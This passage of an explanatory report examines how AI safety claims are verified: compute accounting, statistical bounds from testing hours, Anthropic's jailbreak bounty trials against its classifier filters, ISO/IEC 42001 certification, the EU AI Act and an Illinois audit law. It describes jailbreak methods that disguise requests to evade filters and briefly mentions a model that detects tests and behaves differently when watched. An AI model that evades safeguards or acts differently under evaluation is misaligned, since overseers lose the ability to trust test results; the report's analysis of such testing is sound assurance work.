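Independent evidence might come from the cloud companies that rent out the chips. Their billing records show how many chips a customer rented, for how long, and how they were connected, which puts an upper limit on the size of a training run. A developer could evade this check by splitting the work between several cloud companies, and the check is less reliable when the developer and the cloud company are closely linked. About three-quarters of data centres are outside Europe, which would make the check harder for European regulators.

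A regulator could also investigate any model that performs unusually well for its declared compute. But a developer with an efficient training method would look the same as one that underreported its compute, so this check becomes less reliable as training methods become more efficient, which also makes compute a worse proxy for capability.

More ambitious schemes would collect evidence from the chips. Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model's weights. The developer would keep a record of each training run, detailed enough to prove to an inspector how it arrived at those weights. Governments would also track the supply of chips, so that nobody could build up a large hidden stock. Erben and colleagues judged in 2025 that such a system could be very effective, but that the necessary technology did not yet exist.

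The inspector's task is to check a training record without repeating months of work. *OVIG* (2026) proposes a method for customers who pay someone else to train a model:

1. The trainer saves the state of the model at regular intervals.
2. After training, it publishes a short cryptographic fingerprint of all these saved states, so that it cannot alter one later without detection.
3. Auditors then choose some of the intervals to examine.
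4. The trainer reveals the saved states at the start and end of each one, and the auditors repeat the training in between to see whether they get a matching result.

The trainer doesn't know in advance which intervals the auditors will choose. If it had faked 10 per cent of the intervals and the auditors replayed 30 at random, it would escape detection about 4 per cent of the time. If it had faked only 1 per cent, it would escape about 74 per cent of the time. Sampling is therefore likely to expose large frauds but will usually miss small ones, which is acceptable for a compute figure that needs to be only roughly right. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) applies a similar idea to fine-tuning and lets the customer choose which layers of the model and which training steps to check.

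A successful replay shows that the trainer did the work it declared, but it does not rule out further work on other machines or a secret training run for a different model. Inspectors cannot easily spot such a run by watching individual chips, because training uses the same basic arithmetic as other AI work. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) therefore suggests accounting for as much chip time as possible by other means. For instance, inspectors could rerun some of the jobs a company says its chips ran, or limit the connections between groups of chips so that they cannot jointly carry out a large training run.

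*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) instead proposes installing a device on the cables into and out of a cluster to record its traffic. This avoids having to trust the chips, but the paper does not try to solve the problem of undeclared computers. For now, a certified compute figure is based mostly on the developer's own records, perhaps supported by a cloud company's invoices.

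### Compute promised for safety work

Developers can also make claims about how much compute they devote to safety. In July 2023, OpenAI promised to use 20 per cent of the compute it had secured by then for research, over four years, into controlling AI systems much smarter than people. In May 2024, soon after the leaders of the team responsible resigned, Fortune cited people familiar with the team's work who said it had never received close to that share.

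The pledge would have been difficult to audit even if OpenAI had kept it. It covered a share of the compute secured by a certain date, and AI companies have been adding computers quickly. If a company promised 20 of its 100 units of compute and had 1,000 units four years later, the promised amount would have fallen from 20 per cent of its compute to 2 per cent. The company could also put off using most of the promised compute until the final year, and outsiders would have no grounds before then for saying it had broken its promise.

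An auditor would also have to decide which work counted as safety research. Chip records could confirm how many chips a team had used and for how long, but not what the work was for. Erben and colleagues advise including safety training in a model's compute total, because developers often cannot separate techniques that make a model safer from those that make it more capable. Training a chatbot to follow instructions more reliably, for example, may both reduce accidents and make it a better product. A company could count the same training run towards its safety pledge and its next release, and the chip records would be consistent with both claims.

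## Attesting to hours of testing

The imagined chatbot's certificate also records 3,000 hours of testing. If the hospital learns that the testers saw no serious failure in that time, it can calculate how often the chatbot might still fail, which is more often than most people would guess.

### The 3/t bound

Suppose that failures occur at random, at a steady average rate of λ per hour. The probability of seeing none in *t* hours is then e^(−λt), which shrinks as λ grows. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean record, testers set this probability to 5 per cent:

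*e^(−λt) = 0.05, so λ = 2.996/t, or about 3/t*

If the chatbot runs for 3,000 hours without a failure, its testers can claim with 95 per cent confidence that it fails less than once per 1,000 hours on average. This is the same calculation as the one for 3,000 random cases in *Bounding the Black Box*, with hours in place of cases. At 99 per cent confidence, the same record supports only a claim of less than one failure per 650 hours, while at 50 per cent it supports a claim of less than one per 4,300 hours. *Driving to Safety* (2016), a study of self-driving cars by Kalra and Paddock, reports that the car industry sometimes uses the 50 per cent level for components.

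Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, show that for an observer with no prior opinion about the failure rate, a system that has run for *t* hours without failure has a t/(t + s) probability of surviving another *s* hours. After 3,000 hours without failure, there is therefore an even chance of a failure in the next 3,000.

Both results assume that the test hours resemble real use, that each hour's result is independent of the others, that the system stays the same, and that somebody notices every failure. The first assumption is strong even for ordinary software. Littlewood and Strigini observed that an operating system's reliability differs greatly between sites, and they knew of no way to predict it at one site from tests at another. If the testers spent their 3,000 hours asking the chatbot for legal advice, the hospital has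 learned little about how the chatbot handles drug doses.

### Three thousand hours at Anthropic

The AI company Anthropic ran a test of almost exactly this length. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes filters that check what users send to the company's Claude model and what the model sends back. Anthropic invited 405 people to look for a *universal jailbreak*, a way of prompting that reliably defeats the safeguards on the vast majority of dangerous questions in a field. It offered up to $15,000 for a success and set ten questions related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. About 183 took an active part. They submitted 113 reports, none of which got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail that an unguarded model would give.

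The paper's headline figure of "over 3,000" hours is conservative. Sharma and colleagues divided the usage logs into blocks of time, counted every block in which a participant had used the system, and adjusted the total using participants' self-reported hours. Their central estimate was 4,720 hours, with a 90 per cent interval from 3,242 to 7,417, although they warn that self-reports may inflate these numbers. The 3/t bound is therefore about one universal jailbreak per 1,000 hours using the headline figure, or one per 1,600 using the central estimate. Even the second rate would allow more than 600 universal jailbreaks in a million hours of attack.

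Anthropic's blog post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which has the same title as the paper, gives the results of a public trial that February. In the trial, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours trying to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Four succeeded on all eight, and Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak and another a borderline one.

This result is consistent with the earlier one. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, an observer who knew only of about 3,000 clean hours should have put the chance of a universal jailbreak in the next 3,700 hours at about 55 per cent, and one who knew of 4,720 clean hours should have put it at 44 per cent. After one failure, the 95 per cent bound on the failure rate becomes 4.74/t instead of 3/t, so the public trial supports a claim of fewer than one universal jailbreak per 780 hours.

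The comparison is rough because the trials differed in more than their questions. The prototype in the first test refused about 44 per cent of ordinary traffic. Anthropic then developed a version that raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points, and checked it with automated attacks. A certificate quoting the original hours would have described a system that refused too much ordinary traffic to be sold.

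An hour of attack in these trials also differs from an hour of attack by a criminal. Anthropic points out that its automated grader told participants whether an answer was good enough, whereas a criminal would have to find out by following the instructions. The company also left the filters unchanged during the public trial, though in practice it could have responded to attacks as it noticed them. Both differences made the testers' job easier. But Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that their participants represented only some possible attackers, and that people might find stronger attacks if they had more to gain.

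### What counts as a failure

The number of failures depends on the definition. Willison, a programmer who writes a technology blog, was disappointed that Anthropic had looked only for universal jailbreaks. He thought a method that worked on only some of the questions would still expose a worrying gap. Many methods partly succeeded in this way. In the first test, nine reports got answers to more than six of the ten questions, with half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

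Sharma and colleagues defend their definition by arguing that a novice making a weapon would need reliable help with almost every step. In a simple model based on their most successful participant, an attacker has a 60 per cent chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. Someone who needed detailed answers to ten independent steps would get all of them about 0.6 per cent of the time, but an expert stuck on one step would get the answer 60 per cent of the time. The definition is reasonable for a claim about novices, but Willison's objection matters more if the relying party is worried about people who already know most of what they need.

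One report in the first test appeared to contain a universal jailbreak. Sharma and colleagues traced it to an error in the surrounding software, which let some text through after the filter had flagged it, so they did not count it against the filters. That was fair in a paper about filters, but a hospital buying the whole product should count it as a failure, because its patients would also be exposed to the error.

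### The successor system

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, tested a series of newer designs at Anthropic. They counted a *high-risk vulnerability* when an attack got answers to more than five of eight questions with half the detail of an unguarded model's answers, and a universal jailbreak when it got such answers to all eight.

| Design | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Universal jailbreaks among them |
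|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters for inputs and outputs | 695,000 | 13 | 4 |
| One filter that reads both together | 226,000 | 2 | 1 |
| Cheap filter, then an expensive one for suspicious cases | 569,000 | 5 | 0 |
| Final system | 198,000 | 1 | 0 |

Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and found no universal jailbreak, so the 95 per cent upper bound on the rate of finding one is about one per 580 hours. The new system may well be stronger than the one in the 2025 paper, but its bound is looser because testers spent fewer hours on it.

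Cunningham and colleagues also report that the final system had the lowest rate of high-risk vulnerabilities, at 0.005 per thousand attempts compared with 0.019 for the design with separate filters. The improvement is plausible, but the counts are small. If the final system had been no better than that earlier design, testers would have found an average of 3.7 vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts, and one or none about 12 per cent of the time.

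The design in the third row shows that results can depend on who does the testing. Participants in the reward programme made 569,000 attempts without finding a universal jailbreak. Experts outside the programme then found more than one, using automated tools and a great deal of effort. The participants' record therefore puts an upper limit only on how often people like them would succeed.

### Harms too rare to test for

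One jailbreak per 1,000 hours may be tolerable if each does little damage. For a harm that could kill many people, a regulator might demand fewer than one jailbreak per 10 million hours of use. Testers would then need 30 million hours without a jailbreak. If 3,000 testers each worked 2,000 hours a year, this would take five years, and the developer would have replaced the chatbot several times by then.

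Engineers have known about this problem for decades. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, considers a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Its average time to failure is about 10 billion hours, so testers running 10,000 copies at once would expect to wait 114 years for one failure. Self-driving cars pose a similar problem. Americans suffer about 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles, and Kalra and Paddock calculate that a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to demonstrate with 95 per cent confidence that it was at least that safe. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

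Testing is practical for more common harms. In Kalra and Paddock's figures, reported injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so the same method needs only about 4 million miles to bound the injury rate. Similarly, a developer could measure how often its chatbot gives a wrong dose but have no practical way to measure how often it will contribute to a catastrophe.

Finding and fixing faults makes a program more reliable, but each improvement takes longer than the last. Littlewood and Strigini give data from tests of a command and control system whose engineers tried to fix each fault as it appeared. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, total testing time grew nearly twelvefold, while the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. The most frequent faults tend to appear first, so later testing has to find rarer ones. In one study they cite, about a third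 of the faults in large programs each caused an error only once in every 5,000 years of running.

Stacking safeguards avoids this only if the developer can show that they rarely fail together. If two filters each let through one attack in 1,000, and their failures are independent, both will fail together once in a million attacks. Butler and Finelli explain why nobody should assume independence. In an experiment they describe, 27 separately written versions of the same program ran on a million inputs, and several versions failed on the same input far more often than independence would predict, probably because some inputs are hard for every programmer. Testing cannot easily establish how often safeguards fail together either, since joint failures might occur once in 100,000 hours and a year's testing would probably miss them. Cunningham and colleagues found that two separate filters make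 more similar errors than a separate filter and a detector that reads the model's internal activity, which needs little compute. That is a good reason to combine a filter with such a detector, but it does not justify multiplying their failure rates.

### What process evidence can add

If testing cannot establish that a harm is rare enough, any remaining confidence must come from other sources. Littlewood and Strigini consider an observer who wants to conclude that a system has an even chance of running for a million hours without failing, but can test it for only 1,000. The observer must essentially have believed this before the test began. That belief might rest on the simplicity of the design, the record of similar products or the quality of the developer's methods. This is the strongest case for process attestations, since they can support claims about rare harms that no practical test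 could.

Littlewood and Strigini then ask how much support a development method can give. If a method has succeeded *n* times out of *n*, and the observer began with no opinion of it, the chance that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). A developer whose last eight models had all met a demanding safety target would have a 90 per cent chance of meeting it again. The remaining one-in-ten chance of missing it is far too high if the target exists to prevent a disaster. Even this calculation is generous, because it assumes that the ninth model resembles the other eight and that somebody knows they met the target. They conclude that a development method by itself can justify only modest claims.

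Littlewood and Strigini had not changed their minds 18 years later. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), they complain that engineers still had little hard evidence that recommended practices make software more reliable. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes a standard that omitted guidance on predicting reliability from measurements of the development process, because the available methods did not deserve confidence. *A Direct Path to Dependable Software* (2009) goes further and argues that developers should produce direct evidence that their software is dependable, to make their claims more credible.

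Direct evidence is preferable when a developer can get it. For rare harms from a chatbot, it usually can't, and process evidence adds a little confidence but doesn't make up for the missing direct evidence. Littlewood and Strigini suggest that decision-makers admit their confidence is limited and decide openly whether to accept the risk, set a less demanding target or keep the system out of use.

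### Why hours still matter

Hours of testing cannot prove that a catastrophe is very unlikely, but they are essential for interpreting a negative result because they give a rough measure of *elicitation effort*, which is the time, money, tools and skill that testers spend on drawing out a model's capabilities.

Suppose an unsafe chatbot has a flaw that skilled testers would find once per 100 hours on average, and a safe one has no such flaw. After 10 hours, the testers would have missed the flaw in about 90 per cent of unsafe chatbots, so a clean result is only 1.1 times as likely for a safe chatbot as for an unsafe one. After 100 hours they would have missed it in 37 per cent, and this likelihood ratio is 2.7. After 300 hours they would have missed it in 5 per cent, and the ratio is 20. The hospital should therefore give a clean result after 300 hours much more weight than one after 10,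 even if both certificates contain the words "no serious flaw found".

Time is only one part of elicitation effort, and technique can matter as much. Cunningham and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4 a set of difficult science questions. It got 74.2 per cent right when asked in the ordinary way, but 32.3 per cent with one method of disguising requests from the filters and 49 per cent with another. A tester who used only the first method of disguise would have badly underestimated the model, however long the test lasted.

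### What breaks the inference

The 3/t bound assumes that each hour of testing is an independent chance to find a failure. If testers spend 3,000 hours repeating the same 30 hours of ideas, they have only 30 hours of independent evidence, and the bound rises from one failure per 1,000 hours to one per 10 hours.

Many attempts may also have had no chance of success. Sharma and colleagues tried a random sample of prompts from their reward programme on a version of the model with no safety training or filters. Only about 16 per cent produced a harmful answer, probably because participants had changed the meaning of their questions when rewording them to get past the filters. The rate was about 14 per cent for the normal model and 0.5 per cent for the filtered one. The filters clearly helped, but roughly five in six of the prompts would have failed against almost any model, so their failure was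 not evidence that the filters were good. Testers can detect this problem by also attacking an unprotected copy.

How the testers divide the hours also matters. Participants in Anthropic's public trial averaged about 11 hours each. In the 2026 tests, the one universal jailbreak against the filter that reads inputs and outputs together took 100 hours to find. A certificate for 3,000 hours could cover 300 people who each tried for 10 hours or 30 people who each tried for 100. If an attack takes one person 100 hours of sustained work, everyone in the first group will probably miss it, while the second group has a good chance of finding it.

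The public trial suggests that persistence matters in another way. Nobody cleared all eight questions in the first five days, but four people did in the last two. If participants had worked equally hard every day and succeeded at a steady rate, the chance of all four successes falling in those two days would have been less than 1 per cent. More likely, people learned as they worked through the questions, perhaps encouraged by the prizes that Anthropic announced on the third day. At the end of the fifth day, an auditor could truthfully have certified that nobody had found a universal jailbreak.

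Fixing one fault may introduce another. Littlewood and Strigini see no way to be confident in a fix except to run the repaired software for a long time. Hours spent testing earlier versions therefore count for less, and a developer that tests, patches and tests again should not simply add up the hours from every version.

Testers also have to recognise a failure when it happens. By 2011, faster computers had made very long simulated tests practical, and Littlewood and Strigini thought this made doubts about the testing equipment more important. Both of Anthropic's 2025 trials used language models to grade the answers. In the first, many answers scored well because they were long and full of loosely related detail, so the grader probably exaggerated some failures. In the second, the grader refused to assess about 1 per cent of submissions, and 10 per cent of those for one question. Anthropic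 found that rerunning the grader would have changed 0.26 per cent of outcomes. An error of that size hardly affects an average, but it could matter to a claim that there were no failures.

A model that detects tests, like the coding assistant described by Kovařík and colleagues, can make the bound invalid. Even a modest suspicion of this limits how much confidence testing can provide. Suppose an assessor is 90 per cent sure that a chatbot behaves the same in tests as it does with customers. If she has no other evidence, a million hours of testing without a failure cannot make her more than 90 per cent confident in the bound, because those hours are irrelevant if the chatbot behaves differently with customers. After the first few thousand hours, she would learn more by disguising her tests or examining how the chatbot behaves with customers.

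### An informative statement of hours

The hospital could do much more with "3,000 hours of testing" if the certificate included details like these, which are invented:

- Testers attacked version 4.2 of the chatbot, with the same filters and tools that customers receive. The developer made no changes during the test, and the total excludes hours spent on earlier versions.
- Sixty people took part, 20 of whom had broken similar systems before. They knew how the filters worked and could use automated tools.
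- Usage logs put the total at 3,000 hours, with a 90 per cent interval from 2,400 to 3,800. The ten most persistent testers averaged 120 hours each.
- A failure meant producing a working attack on a named type of hospital server, as judged by two engineers who ran the code.
- There were no failures and 14 partial successes, which an appendix describes. The assessor excluded two reports and gives the reasons.
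- The same testers obtained a working attack from an unfiltered copy after three hours on average.
- The testers found no sign that the chatbot behaved differently when it could tell that it was under test, and the certificate explains how they checked.
- Before testing began, the developer had agreed to withhold the chatbot if anyone found a failure.

The hospital could cautiously use the lower end of the interval and assume a failure rate of at most one per 800 hours of attack by people of similar skill. If it expected such people to spend 80 hours a year attacking its own chatbot, it could put the chance of a successful attack within the year at no more than about 10 per cent.

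## Certifying a developer's management system

A record of 3,000 hours of testing applies to one version of the chatbot. The certified management system concerns how the company works, so it should still be of some use to the hospital when the next version arrives. The main standard, ISO/IEC 42001, dates from December 2023. Any organisation that develops, provides or uses AI can seek certification against it.

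### From scope to certificate

Tamura (2025), in *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process*, and Sigman (2025), in *ISO 42001*, explain how a company obtains a certificate. Both work for Schellman, an American firm that audits companies against the standard. The steps are:

1. The company sets the scope of its management system and states its role, such as producing AI, providing it to others or only using it.
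2. It assesses the risks of its AI systems, such as bias or a lack of transparency, and their likely impact on people and society.
3. It selects controls to deal with those risks. An annex to the standard lists 38 of them under nine objectives. The company records its selection in a "statement of applicability".
4. Auditors spend a day or two reading the documents and checking the design of the system.
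5. Usually 4 to 12 weeks later, they return to see whether the company does what its documents describe. They interview staff and examine records, typically for between three days and three weeks.
6. Once the company has dealt with any failures to meet the standard, it receives a certificate that lasts three years. Auditors carry out a shorter surveillance audit each year and a full audit for renewal.

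Sigman says certification requires compliance with the 38 controls, while Google Cloud's *ISO/IEC 42001* says the standard "does not mandate specific AI controls". Google's description seems more accurate, since a statement of applicability would have little purpose if every control applied to every organization.

The auditors do not try out the AI system in either Schellman account. If one of the developer's controls is to test each model for dangerous abilities, the auditors can ask for the test reports and check that somebody with authority read them before release, but they do not repeat the tests.

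At the top of Tamura's usual ranges, auditors would spend 11 days on the first certification and five on each of two surveillance audits, or 21 days over three years, though a large company may need more. Surveillance audits often cover only a sample of the controls. If auditors checked a random 13 of the 38 controls each year, they would miss a control that lapsed soon after certification in both audits about 43 per cent of the time, or 32 per cent if they checked 13 different controls in the second year.

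Applicants get several chances to fix problems. They can pay for a practice audit, address what the first real audit finds before the second, and then correct whatever the second one finds. A company that keeps making corrections should eventually pass, so the certificate's value probably comes more from the changes that applicants have to make than from auditors rejecting some of them. Sigman mentions that Microsoft requires certification from some suppliers with high-risk uses of AI, so a certificate does less to distinguish those suppliers from one another.

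### Who may certify, and what

Certifiers must themselves meet standards. ISO/IEC 17021-1 applies to bodies that certify management systems of any kind, including those for quality (ISO 9001) and information security (ISO/IEC 27001). ISO/IEC 42006 (ISO/IEC, 2025) adds requirements for bodies that certify AI management systems, covering conflicts of interest, the technical knowledge auditors need, the length of audits, and the suspension or withdrawal of certificates. *BS ISO/IEC 42006* (2025), published by the British standards body BSI, cites the newness of the market as the reason for setting specific criteria for auditors' competence.

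An accreditation body watches a certifier conduct an audit, reviews the certifier's methods and staff, and repeats the process every year. Unaccredited firms also issue certificates. Sigman recalls an organisation that claimed to be the first to hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate before the final draft of the standard had come out.

A separate standard, ISO/IEC 17065, applies to bodies that certify products, processes and services. A product certifier might decide, usually with the help of tests, whether a type of kettle meets the requirements for kettles and, if so, let the maker put a mark on each one. Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, a certifier would decide whether the factory has a working system for managing quality. A factory with an excellent system could still consistently make a badly designed kettle.

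Certifiers distinguish between certifying a management system and certifying a product. Google's cloud business has an ISO 9001 certificate from EY CertifyPoint (2026), which carried out the audit under ISO/IEC 17021-1. According to the small print, the certificate "does not authorize the labelling of products or services". EY CertifyPoint also disclaims "any form of assurance on the performance of the organization being certified", because its assessment relied on samples. A hospital that treated such a certificate as a mark of product quality would be relying on an assurance that the issuer had expressly declined to give.

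### What one product line's certificate covers

Suppose the chatbot's developer has a certificate for its management system, covering the development and supply of hospital chatbots. Two months after a surveillance audit, the developer replaces the model behind the chatbot. The certificate is still valid, and the next audit is ten months away. The hospital can infer that the developer had a procedure for assessing new models and that auditors found the management system in working order at the last audit. But the hospital doesn't know what the procedure required or how the new model did, so it can't infer that the model is safe.

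The same company also sells a coding assistant, which is outside the certificate's scope. The company's managers may well apply the same rules to both products, so the certificate is weak evidence about how the assistant is managed. But a company chooses its own scope and could leave out its riskiest work.

The certificate could still be accurate even if the new model can write a working attack on the hospital's server. The developer might have discovered this ability, decided that a filter reduced the risk enough, and properly recorded its decision. Or it might have run a weak test, found nothing, and properly recorded that. A competent auditor should object if the developer had no way of looking for such risks, but the standard does not require the auditor to look for them. The hospital would learn more from the risk assessment's entry on this ability, with the test results and the reasons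 for release.

The scopes that real developers publish are not always clear enough for this exercise. The broadest, in OpenAI's *Security & privacy*, covers the management system for the company's consumer and business products and its models. Customers cannot use OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026) to check whether that scope includes a particular product, because its table of security and privacy standards has no column for ISO/IEC 42001.

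Google announced its certificate in December 2024, in Manfra's *Google Cloud's commitment to responsible AI is now ISO/IEC certified* (2024). Google Cloud gives the scope as Google Cloud Platform, Google Workspace and the Gemini app. Because the list names only products, a customer cannot tell from it whether auditors looked at how Google trains its Gemini models.

Anthropic (2025) announced an accredited certificate from Schellman in January 2025 but did not name any products. An Anthropic help page lists the standard among the credentials for its commercial products, such as Claude for Work, and directs users of its consumer products to a different page. Among business software makers, Salesforce names three products (Agentforce, Einstein and Slack AI), while ServiceNow states the limits of its certificate in a footnote.

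Anthropic described its certificate as independent validation that it had a comprehensive framework for handling risks. That fairly describes this kind of certificate, as long as readers do not take it as validation of the models. Google and Anthropic both obtained their certificates before ISO/IEC 42006 came out in July 2025, so their first auditors worked without it.

### The European route for high-risk systems

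Article 17 of the EU's AI Act will soon require every provider of a "high-risk" system to have a quality management system. High-risk systems include those for certain listed uses, such as hiring and law enforcement, and those in products that already need outside assessment, such as some medical devices. If the chatbot's developer sold a version as a medical device for calculating drug doses, that version would probably be high-risk.

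Article 43 of the AI Act determines who checks compliance. Under *internal control* (Annex VI), the provider checks its own quality management and technical documentation. Under Annex VII, a *notified body*, an outside assessor designated by a national authority, examines both. AI in regulated products goes through the assessment that the product's own legislation requires, with the AI Act's requirements added.

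| High-risk system | Who assesses it | Duties begin |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses other than biometrics, such as hiring | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
| Biometric systems, such as face recognition | The provider, if it has fully applied the relevant European standards; otherwise a notified body | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products that already need outside assessment, such as medical devices | The notified body for the product | 2 August 2028 |

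These duties were due to begin in August 2026 for the listed uses and August 2027 for products, but the European Parliament and Council (2026) postponed them in a set of amendments known as the Omnibus. The reasons given in the Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) include delays in writing standards and in setting up assessment arrangements in each country.

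For most of the listed uses, then, the route does not require any outsider to examine the system. *EN 18286 Your Guide to the Next Major AI Quality Standard* (Naderi, Shahzad and Tirelli, 2026), a set of slides from BSI, which sells assessments, wrongly states that any provider or deployer of a high-risk system will need a third-party assessment.

Where a notified body is involved, it examines the system more directly. Naderi and colleagues explain that it reviews the technical documentation and can demand more evidence or further tests. If the provider's tests do not satisfy it, it must carry out adequate tests of its own. Annex VII also allows it, as a last resort, to obtain access to the trained model and its parameters. A notified body that is satisfied with the provider's results therefore need not run the system at all.

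Providers can show compliance more easily by following *harmonised standards*, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Once the Commission has cited such a standard in the Official Journal, authorities start by assuming that a system that follows it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. The Commission's request applies this *presumption of conformity* to Articles 9 to 15 of the Act, which deal with matters such as risk, data and accuracy.

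The standard for quality management is EN 18286 (prEN 18286 in draft). According to the Joint Research Centre, the Commission adopted its request for standards in May 2023. The standards bodies took more than three years to produce this one. According to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, it was adopted on 12 July 2026 and takes effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October 2026.

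EN 18286, written by CEN-CENELEC, gives providers a clearer way to show that they meet Article 17, but a provider that follows it gains no presumption that its product is accurate or secure. The standards on those subjects were still drafts in July 2026. EN 18286 will therefore change less for the hospital than CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) suggests when it says that the standard "changes everything".

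A company with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate has already done part of the work for EN 18286. Naderi and colleagues find that the two standards overlap heavily on leadership, planning and internal review. But ISO/IEC 42001 does not, for example, require companies to report serious incidents to the authorities or to have a strategy for complying with the EU AI Act. EN 18286 also requires evidence about each AI system as well as about the organisation, so an auditor has to follow individual products through design, testing and use.

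EN 18286 defines quality as meeting regulatory requirements, including those on health, safety and fundamental rights, so the definition works only where such requirements apply. Naderi and colleagues warn that if a provider with no high-risk systems uses the standard without declaring what it is measuring itself against, the certified quality "collapses toward an empty statement".

The high-risk rules would also do little about the attack on the hospital's server, because they depend mainly on what a system is for. The Act deals with the dangerous abilities of general-purpose models mostly through its separate rules on systemic risk, which use the compute threshold.

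### Adding tests of the system

Some certifiers also sell technical tests. BSI's AI Performance service measures how well a model performs on a dataset and reports the results, including figures for fairness and robustness. Naderi and colleagues present it as a complement to ISO/IEC 42001 certification.

Suppose a hospital wants to buy software that looks for tumours in X-rays. It can learn from the maker's management certificate that the company has a procedure for investigating missed tumours. It might learn from a test report that, in a stated set of images, the software found 48 of 50 tumours in men and 46 of 50 in women. The test report is more useful on the day of purchase. If the maker later retrains the software, those figures will no longer describe the product, but the company should still be investigating the tumours the software misses.

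This kind of testing suits X-ray software better than chatbots. Several of BSI's measures come from ISO/IEC standards on classification, bias, the robustness of neural networks and biometrics, where testers can usually compare the system's answers with correct ones. A set of labelled images can't show whether a chatbot would help a determined attacker. A hospital worried about an attack on its server should therefore ask which tests a combined scheme includes, because a good fairness score has no bearing on that risk.

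### Controls that outlast a model

The best argument for certifying management systems is that developers replace their models faster than outsiders can test them. If the chatbot's developer releases a new version every two months, a three-year certificate will span 18 versions. A rule requiring tests for dangerous abilities before each release applies to all 18. If auditors check five releases and find that the developer followed the rule each time, the formula that Littlewood and Strigini used for development methods gives a six-in-seven chance that it will follow the rule next time.

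Certified companies must also audit themselves, investigate failures and correct the causes. A company that takes this seriously may find faults that no outside tester would have thought to look for, and will keep finding them after the auditors leave.

The weakness in this argument is that the developer writes the rule. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Artificial Intelligence Certification* (2024), produced by an international group that included people from auditing firms, criticizes some early drafts of AI management standards for deliberately leaving the meaning of "responsible" open. The drafts covered how companies make and carry out decisions but did not make clear whether the aim was safety, trustworthiness, efficiency or profit. The group wanted governments to decide the aims because it did not think standards bodies should do so.

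Two developers could both test whether each version of their chatbots can be made to produce attacks on hospital servers. One withholds a version if testers obtain a single working attack in 300 hours. The other withholds it only if more than half of the testers' attempts succeed. Both write down their criteria, keep good records and review their decisions every year. An auditor who finds that each company follows its own rules has good grounds for certifying both, even though the second will release chatbots that the first would withhold. If careless developers can pass by setting themselves easy targets, the certificate's likelihood ratio moves towards 1, which makes it weaker evidence that a developer is careful.

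A company isn't entirely free to choose its own criteria. It has to assess how its AI affects people outside the company, and a good auditor should question criteria that ignore the results. EN 18286 goes further by tying the criteria to the law. But Article 15 of the AI Act requires only an "appropriate" level of accuracy, so somebody still has to choose the number. The objection to companies choosing their own criteria is most serious for dangerous capabilities, because auditors have no generally accepted threshold for showing that a developer's own is too weak.

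A developer could largely answer the objection by publishing its risk criteria with the certificate. The hospital would then know that an outside auditor had found the developer following those criteria, and could judge whether they were strict enough. Some of the largest developers already publish such criteria for catastrophic risks in their frontier AI frameworks, which are their own protocols for assessing and reducing those risks.

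## Auditing a developer against its own safety framework

From 2028, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) will require large AI developers to publish a frontier AI framework and to hire an outside auditor every year to check that they follow it. The act became law in July 2026 and largely follows California's and New York's laws, but Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that only Illinois requires an independent audit.

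Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes a shift from asking companies to document how they manage risk to asking them to show that their processes operate as intended. An auditor can establish whether they do, but the developer still writes the rules, as it does for a certified management system.

### What the Illinois auditor checks

The audit duty applies to a developer that has trained a model above the state's compute threshold and whose group had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. The imagined chatbot is too small to count, so suppose that its developer has trained a successor with 2 × 10²⁶ operations and earns $600 million a year. It would have to:

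1. Write a framework that describes its approach to ten topics. They include the thresholds it uses to decide whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, the safeguards it then applies, its review before release, the security of its model weights, and the danger that a model used inside the company will get around oversight.
2. Publish the framework, follow it and review it at least once a year. After a material change, the developer has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons.
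3. Publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators by the time it releases each new model.
4. Hire an independent auditor every year.
5. Publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it.

The auditor must state in the report whether the developer has "substantially complied", and describe and explain any material deviations. The auditor also assesses the developer's internal controls in detail, including the authority of the senior staff who run them. The report describes the auditor's methods and the kind of information the auditor saw, so readers can tell, for example, whether the auditor examined the test logs or read only the framework and some meeting minutes.

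The audit covers only the requirements of Section 10, which deals with the framework, the reports on new models and false statements, although Skadden describes it as covering the Act's obligations in general. The auditor would check whether the developer followed its own plan for handling incidents, which the framework must describe. The duty to tell the state about a critical safety incident within 72 hours is in Section 15, so the auditor would not have to check whether the developer met that deadline.

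None of the ten topics sets a level of safety. The developer chooses its own thresholds, how long to test, which safeguards are enough and how much risk may remain.

The Act does put numbers on the harm that a framework must address. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

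- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or commit what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
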